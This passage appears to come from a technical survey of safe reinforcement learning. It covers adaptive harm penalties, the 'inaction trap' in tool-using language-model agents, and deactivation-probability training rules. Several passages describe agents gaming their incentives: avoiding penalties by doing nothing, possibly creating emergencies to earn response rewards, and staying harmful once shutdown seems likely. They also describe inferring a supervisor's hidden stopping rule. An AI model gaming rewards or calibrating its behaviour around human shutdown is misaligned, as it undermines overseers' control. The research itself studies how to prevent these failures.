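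The multiplier has a similar jump. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) work out the mathematically best multiplier for a fixed policy. It is 0 when average harm is below the limit and the highest permitted value when average harm is above it. Even perfect measurements of harm would not remove this jump.

#### Why the charge oscillates

Most agents change their policies gradually, which adds a delay. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that λ is essentially a running total of past violations. It grows while harm is above the limit, so it peaks just as harm falls back to the limit. The charge is then too high, and harm keeps falling. λ comes down far enough for harm to rise again only after harm has been below the limit for a while.

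Control engineers know this pattern from thermostats and motors that respond only to accumulated error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind harm, which is typical of such controllers. They added two terms from a standard controller known as PID, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to how fast harm is changing.

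For example, suppose the limit is 25 and average harm falls from 45 to 35 to 25. One version of the charge is 0.01 times the running total of violations, and the other adds 0.05 times the current violation.

| Average harm | Current violation | Running total | Charge from total alone | Charge with added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 35 | 10 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 0 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

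With the added term, the penalty starts high and falls as harm approaches the limit. The rate-of-change term can raise the penalty while harm is rising but still below the limit. In a button-pressing task with a simulated four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues found that the new terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

#### How well adaptive charges work

Zhang and colleagues add two further corrections, using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their method estimates how much harm is changing for reasons other than the penalty, such as the agent finding a more rewarding but riskier route, and adjusts for it. It also starts with a limit close to the agent's current level of harm and gradually tightens it. They compared the methods on simulated robots, using several learning algorithms, including PPO and TD3. The table shows the share of training in which harm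 exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, driving to a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TD3, pushing a box | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, driving to a goal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The improvement was large in three cases and negligible in the fourth, and even the best method exceeded the limit during about two fifths of training. Gradual tightening seems to matter most. In a separate test of PPO on the driving task, the violation rate rose from 33% to 65% without it and to 54% without the estimate of other causes. After training on a simulated swimmer, the final ADRC policies still broke the limit 12 to 14% of the time and the PID policies 28 to 38%.

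In a larger comparison, neither the ordinary nor the PID update was consistently better. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) carried out 2,480 training runs on eight tasks for *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, average harm was 9.1 with the ordinary update and 27.5 with PID, which earned over three times as much reward. In a pushing task with a limit of 25, only PID stayed within the limit. The researchers tested only one PID setting, which left out the term for the rate of change, so better tuning might have improved its results.

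Spoor and colleagues also trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 on each task. The best value varied widely between tasks and between limits for the same task, so a designer can't simply copy a multiplier that worked elsewhere. Training runs could also differ widely even when their average was under the limit. With a limit of 400 on a simulated runner, the ordinary update gave an average of 315 with a standard deviation of 191, so some runs probably ended well over the limit.

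The adaptive method has its own settings to tune. According to OmniSafe, a starting multiplier or step size that is too large can leave the agent with little reward, and one that is too small can let it break the limit. Tuning is harder with several limits at once. *LOCU* (2026) tried various PID settings on a task with multiple limits and found that only a narrow range kept harm fairly steady.

Sootla and colleagues also tested PID, with a budget of 20, in the robot task where other limits on average harm had left some very harmful runs. Average harm was under the budget at 13.7, but one run in ten caused at least 48 units and one in a hundred caused at least 83. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) instead raises the multiplier when too many runs exceed their budget, which limits how often runs go over but not by how much.

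Yu and colleagues start charging the agent before average harm reaches the limit. Their method adds average harm to a second average that gives more weight to high-reward runs, and charges the agent when the sum exceeds the limit. If the limit is 25 and the two averages are 15 and 12, the sum is 27 and the agent faces a small charge. This helps when the most rewarding runs are also the most harmful, because the agent is likely to learn from those. On a set of video-game-like tasks, the method kept average harm within the limit and earned more reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings. Their proof that the method converges covers small problems without neural networks.

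An adaptive multiplier changes between training updates, not within a run as a rising charge does. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the multiplier has no further effect. An agent trained this way won't become more careful after causing harm early in a run unless it can observe its harm count and has learned to respond to it.

### When the charge is too high

Like a large deactivation penalty, a high penalty for harm can stop an unskilled agent from practising its task. The agent may also give up abruptly as the penalty rises. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated report from Weights & Biases, a company that makes experiment-tracking tools, describes agents in SafeLife, a grid world where patterns of cells grow and die. The agents had to complete tasks without disrupting other patterns. When the task was to remove patterns, penalties below about 0.35 made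 little difference. Above that, the agent lost most of its reward before its side effects fell, so a range of penalties produced both low reward and high side effects. When the task was to create patterns, every trained agent scored worse on a combined measure than an agent that did nothing.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested different penalties on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The drone could earn a reward of at most 1 per step and 250 per flight. The baseline agents received a fixed penalty for each step on which the drone broke a limit on position, speed or tilt.

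| Penalty per violation | Task reward after training | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 208 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 210 | 67% |
| 1 | 199 | 75% |
| Above 1 | Training did not converge | Not reported |

The differences in reward are small compared with the variation between flights, but training clearly failed with penalties above 1. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so the drone couldn't follow the path perfectly without breaking them. A penalty above 1 was larger than the reward for a perfect step, so an agent that broke a limit on most steps would have received mostly negative feedback. Ending the run at the first violation also prevented training from converging.

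The researchers had more success when they combined a charge with a safety filter, a separate program that replaces each unsafe action with a similar safe one. The charge depended on how much the filter changed the action, so it gave the agent a measure of its error before any harm occurred. The drone also started each run in a state from which it could stay safe. With all three changes, violations fell to about 0.2% of training steps, and training converged with every charge weight they tried, from 0.1 to 100. These weights multiply the size of a correction, so they aren't directly comparable with the baseline penalties.

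The penalty still mattered with the filter in place. An agent trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 scored 213 with the filter on and 11 with it off, because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. An agent trained with a weight of 10 scored 211 either way, but it still broke some limits with the filter off, so the penalty didn't replace the filter.

The best penalty also depended on the task. In a simpler experiment with a real drone, a fixed penalty of 1 raised the score from 264 to 312 out of 375 and cut the share of training steps with violations from 48% to 14%.

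### The inaction trap

An agent that learns only from penalties can avoid them all by doing nothing. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They trained language models to carry out tasks with software tools, including simulated customer service and system administration, shell commands and mathematical proofs. They aim to improve agents that make phone calls for people, but used these tasks instead because real calls are expensive and can't be undone.

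The training method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If four attempts all fail, they receive the same outcome reward, so the model learns nothing from that reward. Suppose the designer also subtracts 1 point for each rule violation, and the attempts contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 violations. The average score is −1.5, and the attempt with no violations scores 1.5 points above it. Training therefore makes the model more likely to repeat that attempt, even if it avoided violations only by doing nothing.

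Li and Shi found this result when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs. They penalised steps that produced errors and gave no reward for completing a proof. Task success collapsed to about zero in all three training runs. When they added credit for progress, two of three runs still collapsed, and the third reached full success. Reward signals without a penalty avoided the collapse in every run. Because the runs were so few and their results varied so much, Li and Shi draw conclusions only about which signals avoided the collapse, not about the size of the effect.

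They propose four rules for designing penalties:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, such as deleting a database, and not a lack of progress.
2. Keep the reward for completing the task as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action, such as reading a file before changing it.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes the correct action early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and define that action so that the agent can't fake it.

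On the customer service and administration tasks, models trained only on outcomes broke at least one rule in nearly every run. The full method brought violations close to zero while keeping task success high. Without the credits and examples, training didn't reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules. In another test, the model had to read a permissions file and request access before it could make a change. It never tried this on its own, so there was nothing for the credit to reinforce, but it learned the procedure from one example.

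On a set of shell tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 3.71 harmful commands per run when trained only on outcomes and 0.66 when trained with the penalty. With the penalty, it also took about three times as many productive actions, so it hadn't become passive. It completed about 10% of tasks with the penalty and 12% without, a difference within the variation between runs. Both rates were low, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would have as little effect on task completion for a model that usually succeeds.

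Keeping the outcome reward helps only if some attempts succeed. In a bug-fixing experiment where almost none did, credits for running tests and making edits still led the model to act more and break fewer rules, but it fixed no bugs. Part of the increase in activity was inevitable because the credits rewarded those actions directly.

The rules also have to fit the task. On simulated airline bookings, general rules such as confirming before acting led the model into the inaction trap, where it avoided risky actions altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy prevented this, but on average the model did no better with them than with the outcome reward alone. The policy rules could be used to identify forbidden changes to a booking, but not to tell which permitted change the customer wanted.

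A penalty also depends on accurate detection. In another customer service test, a fixed rule cut violations to 0.38 per run with a 33% success rate. Li and Shi then had a copy of the model judge violations. The copy caught every real violation, but about 6% of its reports were false. With penalties based on those reports, the model averaged 0.94 violations per run and completed no tasks. Agents with separate damage sensors can face the same problem if the sensors raise false alarms.

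### Harmful acts and failures to act

The first of the four rules is to penalise harmful acts, not failures to act. A program can check an act when it happens and assign the penalty to the decision that caused the act. Failures to act are harder to define, because at any moment there are countless things the agent is not doing. An agent penalised for each unproductive step can also avoid the penalty by taking no steps.

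The rule alone doesn't prevent inaction. In the proof-writing experiment, the penalty applied only to faulty steps, which are acts, and the model still stopped making useful attempts.

The rule would also fail to penalise harm caused by doing nothing. Suppose a robot caring for an elderly person doesn't call for help when the person falls. If the designer penalises only forbidden acts, such as dropping an object or blocking a door, the robot receives no penalty. A stricter list of forbidden acts could make this worse, because calling for help might risk breaking a rule.

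A penalty for harm received applies whatever caused the harm. Suppose the cool place in the two-place example overheats unless the agent opens a vent, and opening it reduces the agent's reward by 0.5. Each step with the vent closed causes one unit of harm. A penalty for entering the hot place would give the agent no reason to open the vent, but a penalty of 2 per unit of harm would make opening it worthwhile. This only works if the harm reaches the agent's own sensors or the designer's measurements, and the elderly person's injury might not.

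Designers can define some failures as acts that a program can check. Li and Shi penalise overwriting a file that the agent hasn't read and submitting a change that it hasn't tested, but an agent can avoid the second penalty by never submitting anything. Where a duty has a clear deadline, such as calling for help within a minute of a fall, a designer could penalise missing it or reward meeting it. A penalty of 1 and a reward of 1 both make meeting the deadline worth 1 more than missing it, but they have different effects when the agent can end its run early. Penalties for missed duties make continuing less attractive, while rewards make it more attractive and may encourage the agent to create emergencies to respond to.

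## Deactivation that becomes more likely as harm grows

When the two-place agent can see a threshold of 5, it accumulates four units of harm without any risk, but a fifth would certainly end its run. A designer can instead give every harmful step some chance of ending the run, so that the agent risks losing all its future reward with each unit of harm.

The continuation probability at a step is the chance that the run doesn't end there. Write δ₀ for the chance of deactivation at the first step, δ₁ for the second and so on. The agent collects r₂ only if it gets through the first two steps, so its expected total is

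r₀ + γ(1 − δ₀)r₁ + γ²(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)r₂ + …

Each continuation probability multiplies every later reward, just as the discount factor does. If the discount factor is 0.9 and a step has a 20% chance of deactivation, that step multiplies the weight of all later rewards by 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. In effect, the agent's discount factor depends on its own behaviour and falls as harm grows.

### A fixed chance at each hot step

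Suppose the designer removes the threshold from the two-place example and gives each hot step the same chance δ of deactivation. The agent still keeps the reward for its last step. Staying hot until the run ends is worth 3/(1 − 0.9(1 − δ)), and staying cool is worth 10 as before.

| Chance of deactivation per hot step | Value of staying hot | Best policy | Average harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
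| 5% | 20.7 | Stay hot | 20 units |
| 10% | 15.8 | Stay hot | 10 units |
| 20% | 10.7 | Stay hot | 5 units |
| 25% | 9.2 | Stay cool | 0 units |

The two policies are equally good when δ is 2/9, or about 0.22. Above that, the agent never enters the hot place, and below it, the agent stays there until its run ends. It has no reason to leave partway, because it faces the same choice after each hot step it survives. A δ slightly below the cut-off is a poor choice for a designer. When δ is 0.20, the agent takes five units of harm on average and always ends up deactivated, while the agent with a visible threshold of 5 takes four units and survives.

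The cut-off also follows from comparing the gain from one hot step with what it puts at risk. The hot step gains 2 but brings a chance δ of losing a future worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent refuses it when 9δ is more than 2, which means δ is more than about 0.22. The rule therefore works like a harm penalty of 9δ, but its size depends on how much reward the agent expects later. Multiplying every reward by 100 would leave the cut-off at 0.22, whereas an explicit harm penalty would have to be 100 times as large to have the same effect. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward would halve what the agent has to lose and double the cut-off to 0.44.

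Foresight matters for the same reason. The cut-off for the chance of deactivation is 2(1 − γ)/γ, where γ is the discount factor. It is about 2% when γ is 0.99 and reaches 100% when γ is two thirds. At lower discount factors, even certain deactivation doesn't keep the agent out of the hot place.

A designer who wants some harm but not too much can make the chance of deactivation rise with the harm count. Suppose the first hot step has a 10% chance of ending the run, the second 20%, the third 30% and so on, while cool steps carry no risk. An agent that can observe its count takes two hot steps and then stays cool, because a third would gain 2 but lose 2.7 of future value on average. It survives in 72% of runs.

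### Constraints as Terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, turned this idea into a practical training method, whose full name is Constraints as Terminations. They used it on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot with more than 60 limits on its joint torques, joint speeds, foot forces, posture and so on. At each step of training, the chance of deactivation is

δ = the largest, over all limits, of [p × (violation / scale)], with the fraction never above 1.

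- The violation is the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, or 0 if it is within the limit.
- The scale is a moving average of the largest violation of that limit in each recent batch of training data.
- p is the highest chance of deactivation that the designer allows for that limit.

For example, the limit on joint torque was 3 newton-metres. If the scale is currently 2 and p is 0.25, a torque of 4 gives a 12.5% chance of deactivation. A torque of 5 or more gives 25%.

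The simulated robot carries on after a violation, and the software doesn't draw a random number to decide its fate. It only changes the target the algorithm learns from, which becomes

(1 − δ) × (r + γV(s′)).

When δ is 0, this is the ordinary target, and when δ is 1, the agent gets no reward from that step onward. The formula reduces the current reward as well as future ones, so the cut-off in the two-place example falls from 0.22 to about 0.17. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Chane-Sane and colleagues used, the cut-off would again be about 2%.

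#### Scaling and the choice of the largest violation

The moving scale maintains the incentive to reduce violations as the robot improves. Suppose the worst torque violations shrink from 2 to 0.2 during training. The chance that a violation of 0.1 causes deactivation then rises from 1.25% to 12.5%. The scale also lets the designer combine limits in different units without setting a weight for each.

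A disadvantage of this scaling is that the chance of deactivation no longer measures harm in a fixed unit, because each violation is measured relative to the agent's worst recent ones. Suppose the scale is 1, a new batch contains one violation of 100, and the moving average gives the new batch a weight of 5%. The scale rises to 5.95, and a violation of 1, which used to bring the full 25% chance of deactivation, now brings about 4%.

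Taking the largest term prevents many small violations from adding up to near-certain deactivation. If ten violated limits each brought an independent 10% chance of deactivation, the run would end 65% of the time, but under this rule the chance stays at 10%. The drawback is that lesser violations don't raise the chance of deactivation. A robot that already has a 20% chance because of its torque can also exceed its speed limit without increasing that chance, as long as the speed violation alone would bring no more than 20%.

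#### Hard and soft limits

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for hard limits, which covered the force on the robot's feet and collisions of its body or knees. For soft limits, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could explore first and comply later. They compared the method with three alternatives in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs for each.

| Method | Task reward | Time with a torque above the limit |
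|---|---|---|
| End all future reward at any violation | 0 | Learned nothing |
| Graded chance, but every limit hard | 0 | Learned nothing |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based method | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

Ending all future reward at the first violation failed completely. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks at least one of its limits, so it never receives any reward to learn from. If the chance of ending reward grows with the size of the violation, the robot can learn that a smaller violation is better than a larger one, even while it is still breaking the limit.

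Chane-Sane and colleagues then put the trained policies on the real robot and sent it over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. The version rewarded for moving at the requested speed got past the obstacles in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The version that treated failing to move at that speed as a violation succeeded in 91% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Most of the difference in success came from climbing the stairs sideways, where the first version succeeded in 42.5% of attempts and the second in 85%. The first often did not advance. The researchers suspect that the second was more likely to try unsafe movements because standing still was itself a violation.

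Limits that the robot can't meet make the results worse here too. On flat ground, the robot had to follow style rules, such as keeping its body level. When these rules also applied on obstacles, where the robot has to tilt to climb, success fell to 34% and torque violations rose to 3.7%.

### Why some violations remain

Even the best possible policy will sometimes violate the soft limits. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out that a small violation brings only a small chance of deactivation, so the agent accepts it whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose the agent expects to earn 100 in the future and exceeds a soft limit by 1% of the scale. With p at 0.25, the chance of deactivation is 0.25% and the expected loss is about 0.25, so any movement that gains more than that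 is worth the violation. They conclude that designers should treat soft limits as strong preferences and expect some violations to remain after training.

The simulated robot had four legs and an arm on its back, and it had to move its gripper to a requested position while on rough ground in lunar gravity. The soft limits included joint speed, joint torque, foot slip and walking speed. The robot spent as little as a tenth of the time breaking them that a robot trained without limits did. It never broke the hard limits, which covered falls, very hard footfalls and contact between the ground and any part other than its feet. These results come only from simulation, and training with a hard limit doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay within it in situations it hasn't met.

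#### Negative rewards under a survival rule

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also found that this method conflicts with ordinary penalties. Robot designers usually subtract reward for high power use or jerky movement, but 1 − δ multiplies the whole reward for the step, including these penalties. Suppose a violent movement gets a reward of 2 for the task and a penalty of 3 for power, a total of −1. If it also breaks a limit and δ is 0.5, the step counts as only −0.5. If it breaks a hard limit, the step counts as 0, however much power the robot used. High power use and broken torque limits tend to occur together, so the method weakens the power penalty when designers most want it.

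They solve this by rewarding low power instead of penalising high power. The robot gets a bonus of exp(−power/μ), where μ is a constant. The bonus is 1 when the robot uses no power, 0.37 when its power equals μ, and close to 0 when its power is very high. They treat jerky movement and poor balance the same way.

The change ensures that the reward for a step is never negative. Breaking a limit then always lowers the agent's total, whereas with negative rewards it can raise the total by ending the losses early. Power still doesn't matter once the robot breaks a hard limit, because a bonus multiplied by zero is also zero. Chane-Sane and colleagues also assume that rewards are never negative, and note that adding a constant can ensure this. Under a survival rule, though, a constant is also a bonus for staying alive, so the two ways of removing negative rewards can produce different behaviour.

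### One scale for two phases of a task

Using a single scale for each limit causes problems when a task has phases that differ greatly. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to remove debris. It must fly up to a tumbling object, press an arm against each side and stop it from turning. The spacecraft approaches the object at about 0.1 metres per second, but should drift no faster than 0.01 metres per second while the arms are pressing.

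If the drift limit applied throughout, every approach would exceed it by 0.09, although speed is harmless at that stage, and the scale would settle near that figure. A dangerous drift of 0.01 over the limit during the capture would then count as only 11% of a full violation (0.01/0.09). With p at 0.25, the chance of deactivation would be about 3%.

The designers fixed this by splitting the limit in two. A loose limit of 0.08 applies all the time, and a tight limit of 0.01 applies only while an arm is touching the object. The approach can no longer affect the scale of the tight limit, so the same drift now counts as nearly a full violation, and the chance of deactivation rises to about 50%. The new scale accounts for a factor of about nine in this increase. The designers also raised p from 0.25 to 0.5 for the tight limit, which accounts for a factor of two.

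Limits on the object's motion also applied only after contact, but for a different reason. The object tumbles during the approach whatever the spacecraft does, so the agent couldn't have avoided breaking these limits. Because the rule uses the largest violation, breaking them would have reduced all the agent's reward from the first step.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues report that training with the single, unsplit limit failed as they had predicted. With the split limits, the spacecraft completed 99.5% of 1,000 simulated missions. Some violations remained, mostly of the limits on motion:

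| Limit | Share of steps over the limit |
|---|---|
| Collision between object and spacecraft body | 0% |
| Thruster force, turning force and joint torque | 0.12% or less each |
| Contact force on the object | 0.27% |
| Spacecraft drift and rotation during contact | 1.43% and 2.99% |
| Object's speed and rotation during contact | 2.25% and 3.55% |

The last row is partly due to the task, because the object is still turning when the arms first touch it. The other rows show how the agent divided its effort. Collision was the only hard limit, and the contact force had a p of 0.9.

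The chance of deactivation shapes the policy during training and has no effect afterwards. When the object tumbled faster than in training, up to 0.65 radians per second on each axis instead of 0.25, the success rate fell to 80%. The spacecraft exceeded its drift limit during contact in 29% of steps and its rotation limit in 38%, but it still had no collisions.

Designers choose this method over a harm budget when a single bad moment matters. A budget would let the spacecraft hit the object too hard on first contact and make up for it by pressing gently later. Under a survival rule, the impact immediately lowers the agent's chance of staying active, and later good behaviour can't restore it.

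### An exponential rule and the chance of survival

Milosevic and colleagues use a simpler rule, which they call a stochastic decision horizon. The chance of continuing after a step is

exp(−λ × harm in this step),

where the harm is the sum over all limits and λ sets the severity. Because exponentials multiply, the chance of surviving a whole run is exp(−λ × total harm). With λ at 0.2, an agent has an 82% chance of surviving one unit of harm, 37% for five units and 0.7% for 25. It makes no difference whether the harm comes all at once or one unit at a time.

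The exponential rule adds violations together, whereas Constraints as Terminations uses only the largest. Under the exponential rule, an agent that breaks one limit by one unit has an 18% chance of deactivation, and breaking a second limit by one unit raises that chance to 33%. If only the largest violation counted, the second would not change the chance. The exponential rule also has no upper limit below 100%, and its scale does not change during training, so a unit of harm has the same effect throughout training once the designer chooses λ.

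An agent under this rule doesn't need to track its harm count, because past harm multiplies the value of all its remaining options by the same factor and so doesn't change which one is best. The designer therefore doesn't have to add the count to the state, but the agent never becomes more careful as harm accumulates. In the two-place example, the chance of deactivation is the same at every hot step, and the agent takes its twenty-fifth unit as readily as its first. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based only on the current state and action can't reproduce an exact remaining budget.

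#### A lower limit on survival

The exponential rule corresponds to a constraint in which the designer requires the agent's chance of surviving to a random future moment to be at least some level, such as 95%. The discount factor determines how much more likely nearer moments are to be chosen. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a multiplier for this constraint is added to the reward at every step, where it works like the bonuses for staying alive described earlier.

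This approach is easier to handle than adaptive multipliers that set the penalty for harm. Those methods usually need a separate multiplier and set of value estimates for each limit, while this approach uses one multiplier however many limits the designer has. In tasks whose reward already includes a bonus for each step, the constraint may hold without a multiplier.

Requiring a minimum survival rate limits how often large harm occurs. With λ at 0.2, a run with 25 or more units of harm has at most a 0.7% chance of survival. If overall survival is at least 95%, such runs can make up at most about 5% of all runs. The requirement doesn't limit how severe the harm in those runs can be, as in the earlier example of rare but extreme harm.

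Average harm can be calculated from survival only if harm has a particular distribution. If total harm is exponentially distributed with an average of τ, so that small totals are common and large ones increasingly rare, survival is 1/(1 + λτ). When λ is 0.2, limiting average harm to 25 is then the same as requiring survival to be at least 1/6. For other distributions, the two requirements can differ.

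#### Results

Milosevic and colleagues wrote two learning algorithms for this rule. AS-SAC treats a simulated deactivation as the end of the agent's decisions. VT-MPO stops only the reward and still counts later decisions when limiting how far the policy may change. VT-MPO was generally more cautious, while AS-SAC could earn more reward but varied more between training runs.

They first trained simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles to walk. The harm included excessive force on the ground, strain on the joints and walking at the wrong speed. λ rose from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps. They compared VT-MPO with EWA, which adjusts the effort penalty during training. At their best, the two methods scored within two percentage points of each other on how closely the walk matched human movement. On the 90-muscle body, VT-MPO reached its best result after 21 million steps and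 EWA after 90 million. VT-MPO's training was also steadier, probably because its reward didn't keep changing. The comparison is based on three training runs per method.

In one test with the 22-muscle body, a policy trained only to maximise survival earned less task reward and didn't survive any longer. In another test, where walking speed was the only limit, values of λ from 0.05 to 1 changed early training but led to similar walking in the end. One unit of harm brings a 5% chance of deactivation at the lowest of these values and a 63% chance at the highest. Even a 5% chance may deter an agent that has a great deal to lose.

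The second set of experiments used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tests that limits average harm. The limit here was 25 units. The competing methods included CPO and MPO-PID, which uses the PID multiplier described earlier. Across the eight tasks, VT-MPO had the best combination of reward and harm. Both new algorithms caused much less harm than an agent without limits and still earned a competitive reward.

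The results for individual tasks varied more. In CarButton, where a car has to press buttons among obstacles, AS-SAC with a fixed λ either exceeded the harm limit or lost most of its reward. In PointGoal, neither algorithm met the limit after 1 million steps. After 3 million, AS-SAC averaged 23.3 units with a standard deviation of 11.4, so some training runs probably still exceeded the limit. Milosevic and colleagues had expected problems in CarButton because its distribution of harm doesn't have the form that links survival to average harm. A designer with a fixed limit on total harm should therefore check the total directly rather than rely on survival.

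### When the agent has to infer the rule

In all these methods the designer writes the rule and the learning algorithm can use it. A person who stops a machine may follow a rule that nobody has written down. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* models such a person as someone who keeps a private tally. Each action has a hidden cost, the costs add up during the run, and the chance of being stopped at each step is

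1 / (1 + exp(b − total cost so far)),

where b sets how much the person tolerates. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes. With b at 6 and a cost of 1 for each unit of harm, the curve looks like this:

| Harm count | Chance of a stop at this step | Increase from one more unit |
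|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 3 | 4.7% | 7.2 percentage points |
| 5 | 26.9% | 23.1 percentage points |
| 9 | 95.3% | 2.9 percentage points |
| 12 | 99.75% | 0.2 percentage points |

The chance of deactivation applies at every step, including harmless ones. This can make an agent more reckless, as the two-place example shows. If only hot steps carry the risk in the table, the agent causes four units of harm and then stays in the cool place, where the person can't stop it. Now suppose the person can also stop it there, with a chance that depends on the harm already done. After four units, the cool place has a 12% chance of a stop at every step, and staying there forever is worth only 4.8 instead of 10. The agent then does better to stay hot until the person stops it, which takes between five and six steps on average. A person who forgets old mistakes, or a rule that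 lets good behaviour reduce the tally, would give the agent a reason to stop causing harm.

#### Learning from the steps without a stop

The agent never observes the costs, and each run contains at most one stop. It can still learn about the costs from every step, because a step on which the person could have stopped it but didn't is also evidence. The method picks the costs that make the whole record most likely. Each step without a stop adds log(1 − chance of a stop) to the log-likelihood, and a step with a stop adds log(chance of a stop).

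For example, suppose the agent drives over a coin and then continues for 20 steps. If driving over a coin did enough harm to give each of those steps a 10% chance of a stop, the agent would get through all 20 only 12% of the time. Getting through them is therefore fairly strong evidence that the harm is smaller than that. Because the record also contains stops, the agent avoids the survivor's overconfidence described earlier.

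The paper proves a bound on the error in an action's estimated cost. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action, so four times as many tries halve it. An agent that knows the costs needs only its current state and the running total to act optimally, for the same reason that an agent with a visible threshold needs only its remaining budget.

#### When a stop is nearly certain or nearly impossible

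The agent learns most about the effect of added harm when the chance of a stop is near 50%. One more unit of harm then raises that chance by about 23 percentage points, a difference the agent can detect after a few dozen tries. At a harm count of 0, one more unit raises the chance from 0.25% to 0.67%, and the agent would need thousands of steps to notice the difference. At a count of 12, a stop is almost certain with or without another unit, so the agent again learns little about that unit's effect.

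The error bound reflects this through the slope of the curve. At a count of 0, the slope is about a hundredth of its value in the middle, so the agent needs about a hundred times as many tries for the same bound. Very patient and very strict supervisors are therefore both hard to learn from, even if they dislike the same things. The bound uses the flattest part of the curve that any run could reach, so it may be too pessimistic for an agent that stays near the middle.

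#### The driving experiments

The practical version of the method, TermPG, trains three neural networks to estimate the costs. It uses the lowest estimate, so the agent keeps trying actions whose costs are still uncertain. It includes the estimated total cost in the state and multiplies the ordinary estimate of future reward by the estimated chance of continuing. Only the last 30 decisions count towards the total, because the simulated passenger forgets older mistakes.

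In the coin-avoidance task, the agent drove along an endless five-lane road and earned reward for overtaking other cars. The passenger became more likely to end the ride as the car collected more coins. The table shows the average task reward over five training runs.

| Method | Task reward |
|---|---|
| Learned costs (TermPG) | 8.7 |
| Learned costs, without the survival-based discount | 6.9 |
| Fixed penalty for a stop | 5.9 |
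| Neither learned costs nor penalty | 5.3 |
| Memory of the past, but no learned costs | 3.4 |

The fixed penalty helped little, and its advantage of 0.6 is smaller than the variation between runs. It marks a stop as bad, which the loss of future reward already does, but doesn't identify which earlier actions led to the stop. A memory of past events should in principle have been enough for the agent to identify those actions, but the agent with a memory did worst. Learning the costs separately gave the agent the information about its actions that it had failed to work out itself.

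The survival-based discount accounted for about half of the gain from 5.3 to 8.7, probably because actual stops are a noisy signal. An action with a 5% chance of a stop looks harmless in 19 runs out of 20 and disastrous in the other. Multiplying future reward by the estimated chance of survival gives the action the same small penalty every time.

The method still worked when the assumed length of the passenger's memory was wrong. The reward was 7.2 when the assumed length was half the real one and 8.3 when it was double. All these scores measure task reward, not how many coins the agent hit, so the agent may have learned to avoid coins altogether or only to stay below the level at which the passenger became impatient.

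#### Human supervisors and extra penalties

For a more realistic test, five people watched recorded drives by agents of varying skill and marked where they would have ended the ride because of "continual discomfort". This produced 512 examples of stops. A program learned to imitate these judgements and then simulated the passenger while new agents trained, so the agents never interacted with the people directly.

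TermPG earned 8.3 with this passenger. An agent with a fixed penalty but no learned costs earned 7.4, and an agent with neither earned 4.9. TermPG's lead over the fixed-penalty agent was much smaller than in the coin task and well within the variation between runs. Real discomfort may not add up as simply as it does in the model.

The researchers also added explicit penalties to TermPG, either a fixed penalty for each stop or a penalty at every step proportional to the estimated total cost. They ran the same comparison on four simple video games in which the agent incurred hidden costs for habits such as letting enemy bullets come too close.

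| Task | TermPG alone | With a penalty for each stop | With a penalty at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Driving, human judgements | 8.3 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Space Invaders | 9.7 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Seaquest | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Breakout | 8.2 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Asterix | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The penalty for each stop raised the average in one of six tasks, and the penalty at every step raised it in three. The paper's text describes the effect of both penalties in the human test as small, but the rise from 8.3 to 11.8 is more than twice the variation between runs. In Breakout, the penalty at every step reduced the reward by almost three quarters.

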